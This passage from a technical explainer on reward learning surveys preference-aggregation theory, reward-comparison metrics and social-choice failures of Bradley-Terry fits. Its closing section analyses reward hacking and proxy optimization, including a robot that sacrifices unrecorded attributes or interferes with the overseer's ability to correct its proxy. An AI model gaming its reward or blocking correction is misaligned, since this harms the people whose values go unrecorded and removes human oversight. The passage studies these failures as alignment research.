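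p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / Σ s(φ(ξ), φ(ξ′)), summed over all paths ξ′.

The similarity s between two paths is exp(−distance²/2σ²), where the distance is between their feature lists, so it is highest when the paths have the same features. The bandwidth σ determines how far apart two paths must be to count as different. If the three right-hand paths have almost the same features, each has a density of about three, so together they count as one path and the chance of going left returns to one half.

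To test whether people behave this way, the researchers showed participants paths on a grid. When each side had one good path, 47.5% chose the left. In a second group, which saw one good path on the left and three on the right, 41% chose the left. For this group, the Boltzmann model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. Although the second group had only 37 people, the researchers could reject the Boltzmann prediction but not the LESS one.

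The LESS correction doesn't always help. When simulated people chose according to the Boltzmann model, that model inferred their goals better than LESS did. In tests with a real robot arm, 12 people demonstrated how to carry a mug, and the robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of possible paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results across small samples if the robot learned from one person's demonstration, but the Boltzmann model was more consistent if the robot learned from all 12 at once.

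LESS can also require the outcome description to include features that don't affect anyone's reward. On the grid, participants were given only two criteria, path length and avoiding the obstacle. If the robot recorded only these, all four good paths would have identical features and a density of four, and LESS would predict 25% for the left path, just as the Boltzmann model does for equally good paths. To group the right-hand paths, the robot needs a feature for the side of the obstacle, but the sufficiency test for descriptions would let a designer delete that feature if nobody's reward depends on it.

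Bobu and colleagues tested a version of this problem by hiding two such features from the robot. LESS still inferred goals better on average, though they take the result "with a grain of salt" because a hidden feature could, in the worst case, separate all the options. They suggest that a designer can measure similarity between whole paths instead of features. But any distance that adds up differences in several quantities depends on their units. If the designer switches one feature to millimetres without changing σ, two paths that used to count as near-duplicates may count as unrelated.

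### Near-copies in the training data

Engineers also fit the Bradley-Terry model to comparisons of language-model answers, where the near-duplicates are in the training data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a model asked the same question many times tends to produce a few basic answers in many wordings. The number of wordings of each answer in the data depends as much on sampling and filtering as on what people prefer.

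Adding a copy of an answer can change the fitted rewards even for one person who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose she prefers answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and the learner fits a separate reward for each answer with a squared penalty of λ = 0.1. If each pair counts once, at its true win rate, the fitted gap between A and B is 1.54. An exact copy of B adds another comparison that favours A while λ stays the same, so the gap grows to 1.69.

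The order of the answers doesn't change, but the size of the gap between their rewards matters once a language model trains on the reward. In the standard set-up that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β·r), where r is the answer's reward and a larger β means stronger optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 10, the larger gap makes the odds of A over B more than four times as high as before.

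Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define the property that fails here. A learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new item within ε of an existing one has only small effects:

- The new item and the one it resembles get rewards that differ by at most δ.
- The reward of every item already in the data changes by at most δ.

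The definition assumes that the data contain the true win rates, so it doesn't penalize a method for learning something new from extra answers.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard penalized fit isn't robust by giving an example in which adding a copy of an item changes which item ranks first. The fit ranks items by their average win rate against everything in the data, with an item's win rate against itself set to one half. In their example, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64%, and C beats A 55%. These rates come from three groups of people who disagree, but one person with circular preferences, like Maurice, could also produce them.

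| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total | Total with a second C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

B does better against C than A does, so adding a copy of C moves B into first place. Borda scoring has the same weakness, but it uses ranks instead of win rates.

Their remedy gives each item a weight v(x) for how much of the space of possible items it represents. The designer places the items in a space, usually by turning each text into an embedding, and defines v(x) as the share of the space that lies closer to x than to any other item. The learner then minimizes

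−Σ v(x)·v(y)·P(x preferred to y)·log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))) + (λ/2)·Σ v(x)·r(x)²,

with the first sum over all ordered pairs. A near-copy mostly takes its weight from the item it resembles, so it changes little else. In the example with 90%, splitting B's weight between B and its copy leaves the gap exactly as it was. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust if people's rewards change gradually with distance in the space.

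The researchers also tested this on descriptions of Paris. One language model wrote the descriptions and stood in for three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward at first, but gave art the highest after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted fit barely changed. Because the researchers built the data to contain the problem, the result shows that it can occur with real text, but not how common it is.

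The weights depend on how the designer measures distance. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the calculation with items at three corners of a unit square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Suppose these items are C, A and B from the table. B overtakes A on weighted win rate if C's weight exceeds about 0.42. C's weight is only 0.375, so A wins. If the designer records the first coordinate in units a tenth as large, the square becomes a long rectangle and C's weight rises to 0.50, so B wins. The change of unit has the same effect as the copy of C that the weights were meant to neutralize.

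Nearest-item weights can also give near-copies very different weights. When Procaccia and colleagues add an item at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of 0.395 and the weight of its neighbour at (1, 1) falls to 0.025. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026), which is mainly about coordinated posting on social media, requires close items to have similar weights. For each distance up to a chosen maximum, its method links every pair of items within that distance of each other. The simplest version groups items that have exactly the same links, divides the weight equally between groups, and then averages the result over all the distances.

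This works with any measure of distance and doesn't require dividing up the volume of a surrounding space, so adding a dimension on which all items agree changes nothing. But the designer still has to supply the distance measure and the maximum distance beyond which items count as unrelated. Berriaud and colleagues want people to choose the measure openly and by agreement. Halpern and colleagues similarly conclude that with robust methods, the designer has to decide which answers count as close instead of finding duplicates.

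### Changes of reward that make no difference

Two learned rewards can look quite different and still lead to the same behaviour, so comparing their weights one by one can exaggerate how much a change of encoding matters. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) list changes to a reward function that leave the best policies the same in every environment with the same states and actions. Their agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

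One can multiply all rewards by a positive number or add a constant to each. One can also add potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole path, the added terms cancel in pairs:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

The remaining term depends only on where the agent starts, so it can't change how policies rank. A designer could therefore reward a robot for each step toward the kitchen, provided the designer also penalises each step back.

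If the environment's transition probabilities are also fixed, more changes to the reward leave the ranking of policies the same. Suppose pushing a cup moves it left or right with equal probability. Adding 1 to the reward for left and subtracting 1 from the reward for right leaves every action's expected reward the same. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and this kind of redistribution among next states.

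The two fits in the units example don't differ in any of these ways, since an agent would accept a trade under one fit and refuse it under the other. The same reward can be written in either unit, but applying the same penalty to the new numbers changed the fit.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Gleave and colleagues turn this list into a measure called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first removes shaping by replacing each reward with a standard form:

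C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters are states and actions drawn from distributions the designer chooses, and E is the average over those draws. Rewards that differ only by shaping have the same standard form. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen sample of transitions, which removes the effect of each reward's scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite rewards.

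Comparing rewards directly can reveal differences that don't show up in the resulting behaviour. Two of the grid-world rewards in the EPIC paper lead to the same best route when every move succeeds, but to different routes when the agent may slip toward a cliff. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

But the EPIC distance depends on the chosen sample. If the two fits from the units example are treated as rewards for reaching a state, putting them in standard form only subtracts their averages. When the two features, measured in their original units, are uncorrelated and vary equally in the sample, the distance between the fits is 0.38. When the second feature varies only a tenth as much as the first, the distance falls to 0.05. The two fits still score the trade differently, but the sample now contains few transitions where that difference matters.

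Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this. It matches the true reward except near one remote state, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4 by the true reward, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 when the sample came from random movement, and 0.00005 when it came from an expert who headed straight for the goal. With a mixture of the two, which reached the remote state, the distance was 0.397. For the four learned rewards they tested, the choice among these samples affected the distance much less and didn't change the ranking.

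*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's standard form uses such a broad sample that it evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are unreliable.

Skalse and colleagues instead build the environment's transition probabilities into the measure. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics remove shaping and redistribution among next states, divide what is left by its size, and measure the distance between the resulting rewards. This distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from using one reward in place of the other, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC guarantees neither bound. No single measure could give the lower bound for every environment, because where actions have no effect,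 even opposite rewards cause no loss.

In small random environments, one STARC metric had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. The guarantees cover only finite sets of states and actions. In a continuous simulation of a robot arm, the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples, and their estimate for two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 when it should have been 0. The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order.

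Both measures start from a list of states. EPIC leaves out any state that never appears in its distributions, and STARC leaves out states that the agent can't reach in the given environment. Neither can detect a difference that the states don't record, so if the states didn't include tilt, the distance between the coffee robot's two weightings would be zero on any sample.

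## Learning one reward from many voices: what a fixed feature space cannot express

Most of the learners described so far used one person's answers. Companies that train language models usually pool comparisons from many raters and fit one reward to all of them. Some also write down principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and have a person or a model judge which of two answers fits a principle better. In both cases, fitting the reward also combines value functions that disagree, and the feature list limits what the combination can be.

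Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) call this problem linear social choice in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. An item, usually a prompt and one response, has a list of features x. Voter i has a list of weights vᵢ and prefers the item with the higher score vᵢ·x. The learned reward must have the same form, r(x) = θ·x, with a single list of weights θ. Multiplying a voter's weights by ten changes none of her preferences, so the model represents her as a direction in feature space, the one in which items get better for her. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, apply the same model to written principles, with each principle as a voter.

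Linearity restricts the reward less than it seems to. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that the reward has to be linear in the chosen features, not in an item's raw attributes.

### Two rankings out of six

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give a minimal example of what a feature list can rule out. Three items have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2. The other four rankings are impossible, including any that puts the middle item first. This reward therefore can't represent the ranking of someone who prefers warm coffee to both cold and scalding coffee.

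Adding the square of the feature solves the problem. The items become (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), and their rewards are 0, θ₁ + θ₂ and 2θ₁ + 4θ₂. To give the middle item any reward p and the last item any reward q, the designer sets

θ₁ = 2p − q/2 and θ₂ = q/2 − p.

All six rankings are now possible. Weights of 3.5 and −1.5, for example, give rewards of 0, 2 and 1, so the middle item comes first.

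With d features, every ranking of up to d + 1 items is possible unless the items are specially arranged, such as three points on a line. With many more items, most rankings are impossible. With two features, each pair of items changes order twice as the direction of θ turns through a full circle, so m items have at most m(m − 1) rankings. For ten items, that is 90 rankings out of more than 3.6 million.

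Even if the features can represent every voter's own ranking, they may not be able to represent the majority's. In this model, though, there is always a linear reward that respects every unanimous preference, such as the one that averages the voters' weights. If every voter scores item a above item b, that reward does too, because the average of positive differences is positive. But the learner is given the voters' comparisons, not their weights, and the usual way of fitting a reward to comparisons can produce one that violates a unanimous preference.

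### How fitting can reverse a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues test fitting methods against two conditions from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers a to b, a gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking that some linear reward can represent, the learned reward reproduces that ranking.

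The usual methods choose θ to minimize a total loss:

L(θ) = Σ n(a, b)·ℓ(r(b) − r(a)), summed over all ordered pairs,

where n(a, b) is the number of voters who prefer a to b. With ℓ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), this is the Bradley-Terry fit. The theorem covers any loss ℓ that is lower somewhere than at zero and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. For every such loss, there are items and voters for which the fit violates both conditions, even if the learner has each voter's complete ranking.

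Hollender and Kraiczy give a simple version of the counterexample with three items, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). 60% of voters have weights (1, 1), so they rank the items a, b, c. The other 40% have weights (−1, 0) and rank them c, b, a. Voters split 60 to 40 on every pair, so the Bradley-Terry fit spaces the rewards evenly, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. The fitted weights are therefore about (0.27, 0), which means the second feature has no effect on the reward.

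We now add a near-copy of each item, with the copy of c at (−ε, 2ε) for some tiny ε. Both groups score this copy at +ε, so everybody prefers it to c. But if ε is small enough, the new items hardly change the fitted weights, and the copy's reward is about −0.27ε, so the fit ranks it below c. The fit also breaks majority consistency, because the 60% group's ranking is a majority ranking that a linear reward can represent.

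Earlier work cited by Ge and colleagues showed that the Bradley-Terry fit would respect unanimity if the learner could give every item its own reward. It fails here because the items share a few weights, which the fit adjusts mainly to the pairs that are far apart.

One possible repair is to penalize the reward only for disagreeing with the majority on a pair, regardless of the majority's size. This restores majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues prove that if a method's output must be linear and it uses only the majority's direction on each pair, it violates Pareto optimality for some voters.

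Their own rule is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. An item's Copeland score is the number of other items it beats by majority. The rule fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it tries the remaining items from the highest score down and places the first one for which some θ can produce the ranking so far, including that item, and respect all unanimous preferences. The rule satisfies both conditions. It also ranks first any item that a majority puts first, and a winning item still wins if a voter moves it up. Ranking m items requires solving up to about m² small optimization problems. The rule assumes that linear weights can represent every voter's ranking, and Nasipuri and colleagues note that it returns nothing if no θ respects all the unanimous preferences.

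### A single voter overruled

The same failure can occur with only one voter if the learner limits the size of the weights, as learners usually do. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for a family of cases. In one of them, the voter has weights (0.5, 1), and the items are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). She scores them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so she ranks them a, c, b. The learner is given all three of her comparisons and searches for the θ of length 1 with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss.

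Writing θ = (cos t, sin t) leaves one unknown, the angle t. The loss is

ln(1 + e^(−cos t)) + ln(1 + e^(−1.1 cos t + 0.1 sin t)) + ln(1 + e^(0.1 cos t − 0.1 sin t)),

with one term each for a over b, a over c, and c over b. It is lowest at t ≈ 0.055, or about three degrees, where θ ≈ (0.998, 0.055). The voter's own direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.447, 0.894).

| Comparison | Difference in features | Reward gap and loss, voter's direction | Reward gap and loss, fitted direction |
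|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | (1, 0) | 0.45, loss 0.494 | 1.00, loss 0.314 |
| a over c | (1.1, −0.1) | 0.40, loss 0.512 | 1.09, loss 0.289 |
| c over b | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.04, loss 0.671 | −0.09, loss 0.741 |
| Total loss | | 1.677 | 1.344 |

The fitted reward ranks b above c, although the only voter prefers c to b. Her own direction gets all three comparisons right but has a higher loss than the fitted reward. Any direction that ranks c above b has a loss of at least 1.49.

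Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on θ to a budget. Each comparison pulls θ in the direction of its feature difference, with a strength proportional to the length of that difference. The difference between a and b is seven times as long as the one between c and b. Two of the three comparisons also point in almost the same direction, so their pulls add up. The total loss is therefore lowest when nearly the whole budget goes to the first feature, even though the fit then gets the short comparison slightly wrong. The learner would have to count the voter's preference for c over b eight times before the fit ranked c above b.

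With several voters, no explicit limit is necessary. If some prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, the loss penalizes a large gap in either direction, which keeps the weights small.

The reversed items, b and c, are close together, and the voter barely cares about the difference between them. But a linear reward that ranks two items in the wrong order also misranks items much further apart in the same direction. An item at (−10, 10) is worth 5 to this voter, ten times as much as a, but its fitted reward is about −9.4, far below that of every other item.

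### More flexible rewards and more even data

Using a more flexible reward, such as a polynomial in the features, doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomials of any fixed degree, there is a set of items on which the fitted reward violates both Pareto optimality and majority consistency.

In Hollender and Kraiczy's construction, two-thirds of the votes come from a voter who cares only about the first feature, x, and the rest from one who cares only about the second, y. Two items are nearly identical, but one is slightly better on both features, so both voters prefer it. The voters disagree about every other pair. Among the remaining items, y falls quickly as x rises. They place these items so that the reward −x − y fits the votes as well as any rewards could, and no other polynomial of the allowed degree fits them equally well. But −x − y falls when either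 feature rises, so it gives the lower reward to the item both voters prefer. The construction needs 8 items for polynomials of degree two and 112 for degree ten, so it takes a larger dataset to make a more flexible reward fail in this way.

They prove a similar result about Pareto optimality for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, given a suitable limit on the parameters. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the networks behind language models.

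Changing the data works better. Suppose the feature differences between compared items cover all directions evenly and all have the same length. Then a linear reward fitted with Bradley-Terry or a similar loss satisfies Pareto optimality, provided that at least two voters have different directions. This holds even for pairs of items that nobody compared.

The proof relies on symmetry. With such data, and for θ of a given length, each voter's loss depends only on the angle between θ and her own direction. If θ reversed a preference that all voters share, the learner could turn θ closer to every voter's direction. That would lower every voter's loss, so the original θ can't have been the best fit.

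Both conditions on the data matter. If the directions are even but the lengths vary with direction, as the distance from the centre of an ellipse to its edge does, the Bradley-Terry fit can violate Pareto optimality again. A designer can equalize the lengths by dividing each difference by its own length before computing the loss. In the one-voter example, this puts c above b, but only by a tiny margin, because two of the three comparisons still point nearly the same way. Evening out the directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

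Whether directions are evenly spread depends on the description. If the designer records one feature in units a tenth as large, directions that were evenly spread cluster along that feature. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether a feature space has any natural standard of evenness. The measure over options raised the same difficulty for normalization.

Majority consistency can fail even with perfectly even data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. With two groups of voters, it would require the reward to follow the larger group's direction entirely, and to switch as soon as the other group passed 50%. A designer may prefer a reward that shifts gradually as the groups' shares change.

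### Measuring what the features cannot express

Both Ge and colleagues and Hollender and Kraiczy assume that each voter's preferences are linear in the features. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption and measure how far a linear reward falls short. They give each item c a correction εc, which they call slack:

r(c) = θ·x(c) + εc.

A linear program then chooses the weights and corrections that minimize the total slack, Σ|εc|, while keeping every unanimous or majority preference satisfied by at least a margin η. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method first drops enough of them to break it, but never drops a unanimous one.

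In the earlier example with items at 0, 1 and 2, if everyone ranks the item at 1 highest, then the item at 2, then the item at 0, the optimal solution with a margin of 1 is a weight of 0.5 and a correction of 1.5 for the item at 1. The items at 0, 1 and 2 then have rewards of 0, 2 and 1, respectively.

For m items, the smallest total slack is at most η·⌊m²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Setting θ to zero and spacing the items η apart with corrections alone always achieves this bound. For three items and a margin of 1, the bound is 2. Some sets of items need at least half this much slack, so no general bound can be less than half as large.

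A small total slack can therefore mean only that the designer chose a small margin. A positive total also doesn't prove that no linear reward would work, because a smaller margin might need no slack. A more reliable test subtracts the features of the less preferred item from those of the preferred item in each comparison. If some of these differences, each multiplied by a positive number, add up to zero, no linear reward can satisfy all the preferences. In the example, the middle item minus the last is −1, and the last minus the first is 2. Twice the first difference plus the second is zero, so no weight can satisfy both preferences.

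The corrections don't help with a response that nobody has rated, so in practice the designer can deploy only θ. But minimizing the total slack can produce a bad θ. Suppose four items have feature values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and a voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. Minimizing slack gives the feature a negative weight, which reverses four of her six preferences, while a positive weight would reverse only two. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty, weighted by λ, on the amount by which θ alone falls short of the margin on each pair. However large λ is, the total slack stays below (η + Δ√d)·⌊m²/4⌋, where d is the number of features and Δ is the largest distance between two compared items.

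They tested this on data from a project in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements that a language model had written about a political question. They used 500 questions, or 2,000 statements, and an embedding with 768 features, and repeated the test with fewer features. The table gives the percentage of majority preferences, and of unanimous ones, that the deployed weights reversed.

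| Features | All majority pairs, Bradley-Terry | All majority pairs, slack method | Unanimous pairs, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs, slack method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.71 | 23.48 | 8.34 | 9.26 |
| 500 | 20.50 | 13.31 | 3.34 | 5.07 |
| 768 | 17.51 | 1.39 | 2.24 | 0.44 |

With all 768 features, violations fall by 16.12 percentage points. Most of that reduction disappears with 150 features. At 150 and 500 features, the slack method reverses more unanimous preferences than Bradley-Terry, probably because the slack method treats a three-to-two majority like a unanimous vote, while Bradley-Terry counts every voter.

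The result is also little evidence about new statements, since the researchers counted violations on the same comparisons they had used for fitting. They also kept the Bradley-Terry weights between −1 and 1 and stopped the fit after at most 100 steps, which may have made it look worse than necessary.

### Differences between raters that nobody recorded

A pooled dataset usually doesn't include who made each comparison or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They show that if the learner can give every item its own reward and the compared pairs are a uniform random sample, the standard Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their average win rate. When those rates come from pooling raters who disagree, this amounts to Borda scoring, even though nobody chose that voting rule.

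Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to everyone else. Including it is better on average, since 0.2·10 − 0.8·1 = 1.2. But 80% of comparisons favour omitting it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

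Siththaranjan and colleagues show that each rater in effect scores an item by its percentile in her own ranking, so very strong preferences count for little more than moderate ones. This can help if a few raters have extreme and dangerous preferences. The fitted ranking agrees with the ranking by average value when the hidden differences act like random noise of equal size for every item. But in general, no method can recover the average values from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, bound how much total welfare a voting rule can lose by using rankings alone. If utilities are linear in the features, the bounds depend on the number of features and not on the number of voters or items.

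Hidden context is also missing from the outcome description. If the description recorded the user's income, the reward for mentioning the grant could be high for some users and low for others. Designers often can't record such context, so Siththaranjan and colleagues learn a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded affects people's judgments.

They tried this on a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the learner which was which. They measured how often the learned rewards favoured a harmful answer over a safe one on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The rate was 52.4% for a reward trained only on the helpfulness data, 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness data, and 25.1% for one trained on both. Scoring each response by the low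 end of its range reduced that last rate to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### How much of this carries over to practice

The theorems assume fixed features and a linear reward. Reward models for language models usually end in a linear layer on top of an embedding, so Ge and colleagues treat the embedding as the feature list, but in practice training often changes the embedding too. Hollender and Kraiczy justify linear principles by the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that some high-level concepts correspond to directions in a network's internal space. They call this a simplifying assumption, and it may hold better for concepts like toxicity than for ones like fairness. The deliberation data offer more direct evidence. With a general-purpose embedding and real raters, the linear Bradley-Terry fit reversed about one unanimous preference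 in 45, so the failure does occur outside constructed examples, though not often.

Richer features can't remove disagreement between raters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward's excess loss into two parts: the information that the embedding discards, and the inconsistency that remains in the pooled preferences. In the paper's example, raters prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each time by two to one. An embedding that can't distinguish 1 from 3 hides the cycle. A finer embedding reveals it, but no scores can fit it, as with Maurice's circular preferences. In tests on ratings of jokes and sushi, adding dimensions reduced the discarded information but increased the inconsistency, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The rise beyond that point probably comes from imperfect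 fitting, since a perfectly fitted reward could ignore the added dimensions and do no worse.

Pareto optimality matters only where all voters agree. The violation rates in the deliberation experiment imply that about a quarter of the majority preferences were unanimous among the five raters. Unanimity becomes rarer as groups grow. If each rater independently prefers one answer with probability 0.8, five raters all prefer it about a third of the time, and fifty do so about once in 70,000 cases. With a large pool of raters, a designer should therefore worry more about how the fit weighs majorities against minorities. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that under linear utilities, a single comparison from each voter is enough to find the item with the highest total welfare, but not to determine how unequally that welfare is spread.

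Hollender and Kraiczy consider Pareto optimality more relevant to principles, since a developer may use only a few. A reward is clearly defective if it prefers an answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another. But principles often disagree too. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, sort comparisons by whether the relevant principles agree, conflict or don't settle the matter. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), they found that a large part of the training data falls into the last two categories.

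They also found that human annotators often choose the answer that is worse under every relevant principle. Spreading the comparisons evenly wouldn't correct this, because the theorem about even data assumes that each comparison correctly applies a principle.

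## What optimization does when the description is wrong

In the deliberation data, a linear reward reversed about one in 45 unanimous preferences. An error rate that low matters little when people use the reward to rank existing answers. But an agent trained on the reward searches for whatever scores highest. If the reward leaves out something people care about, the highest-scoring outcomes may sacrifice it.

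### Attributes that the reward doesn't mention

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes where this search leads when resources are limited. In its model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and because they all draw on shared resources, the robot can't raise them all without limit. The person gives the robot a proxy utility that rises with only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot then changes the state until the proxy can go no higher.

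Their first theorem is that if the state settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still raise the proxy by lowering an unmentioned attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on a mentioned one, so the state would not yet have settled.

Suppose two attributes, a and b, share 10 units, and true value is √a + √b. The proxy mentions only a.

| Units of a | Units of b | Proxy, √a | True value |
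|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

A robot that starts with 2 units of *a* does good until the split is even, and harm after that. The last unit alone accounts for almost two-thirds of the drop from 4.47 to 3.16.

The theorem doesn't imply that the end state is bad. If true value were 2a + b, giving everything to a would be the best choice. The second theorem gives the condition for a severe loss. For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a compact set. Loosely, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, every incomplete proxy can drive utility below any given level if and only if this condition holds.

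In the square-root example, b can't fall below zero, so true value can't fall below 3.16. Suppose instead that true value is −e^(−a) − e^(−b), and that b can go negative, like a bank balance. The even split is then worth about −0.01, but true value falls to about −148 when the robot pushes b down to −5, and to about −22,000 at −10. If true value were a + b, the robot could move units from b to a forever without loss.

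Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content feed whose designers reward ad revenue and engagement quality, because diversity and community well-being are harder to measure. In their simulation, total value rises, levels off and then drops below its starting point, whichever two of the four attributes the designers reward.

The more recent *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar result using a 1991 economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, in which an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks. The paper finds that any optimized agent puts too little effort into the dimensions of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. It adds that the share of quality dimensions that evaluation covers shrinks toward zero as agents gain tools, because the number of dimensions grows with the number of tool combinations. Going from 10 tools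 to 100, for example, raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 4,950.

### The same damage from a wrong weight

A designer can also lose value by recording both attributes but weighting them badly. If the proxy is 2√a + √b, the robot chooses 8 units of a and 2 of b, for a true value of 4.24. If the proxy is 10√a + √b, it keeps only a tenth of a unit for b, and true value falls to 3.46. As the weight on a grows, the result approaches that of leaving b out, so the designer can't tell from the size of a loss which mistake caused it.

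The mistake is in the weights if some other weights on the recorded features would rank outcomes correctly, and in the description if none would. When √a and √b are recorded, equal weights rank outcomes correctly, so the mistake is in the weights. When only a is recorded, no weights do, so the mistake is in the description.

Optimization can also go wrong when the description is sufficient but the reward has the wrong form. Suppose the designer records a and b directly and uses the linear reward 1.1a + b. The robot gives all 10 units to a, as if b were missing, although the weights differ by only 10%. The description passes the sufficiency test because a and b determine the true value, but a weighted sum of them can't express that the first units of each matter most.

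### Remedies and what they assume

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to forbid the robot to change any unmentioned attribute. The proxy is then the true utility with those attributes fixed, so any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. If a starts at 2 and b at 5, with 3 units unused, the robot uses them to raise a to 5 and leaves b at 5, which increases true utility from 3.65 to 4.47. But the robot has to recognize and protect attributes that nobody listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard.

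Another is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the robot off. This doesn't help against a worst-case robot, which could wreck b for a tiny gain in a before she reacts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for a mentioned one. The person should then mention the attributes where one more unit of resource currently adds the most utility. With a at 2 and b at 8, a little more a is worth twice as much as a little more b, so she mentions a and stops the robot at the even split.

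This works if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast she reacts and doesn't interfere with her ability to change the proxy. She also has to know all the attributes well enough to compare them. The remedy therefore helps a designer who can't fit every attribute into the reward, but not one who never thought of b.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

In these examples the robot treated its proxy as exactly right. A robot that is uncertain about the reward might detect when it is about to do something the designer never considered. Inverse reward design is based on this idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied it to a robot that encounters lava after its designer had planned only for grass and dirt.

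The method begins with a model of the designer. She has true weights w* in mind, writes proxy weights w̃, and sees how the robot behaves in a training world. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of the robot's paths in that world when it optimizes w̃. The better this behaviour is by her true weights, the more likely she is to write that proxy:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β·w*·φ̃)

A larger β stands for a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's credence in each possible list of true weights:

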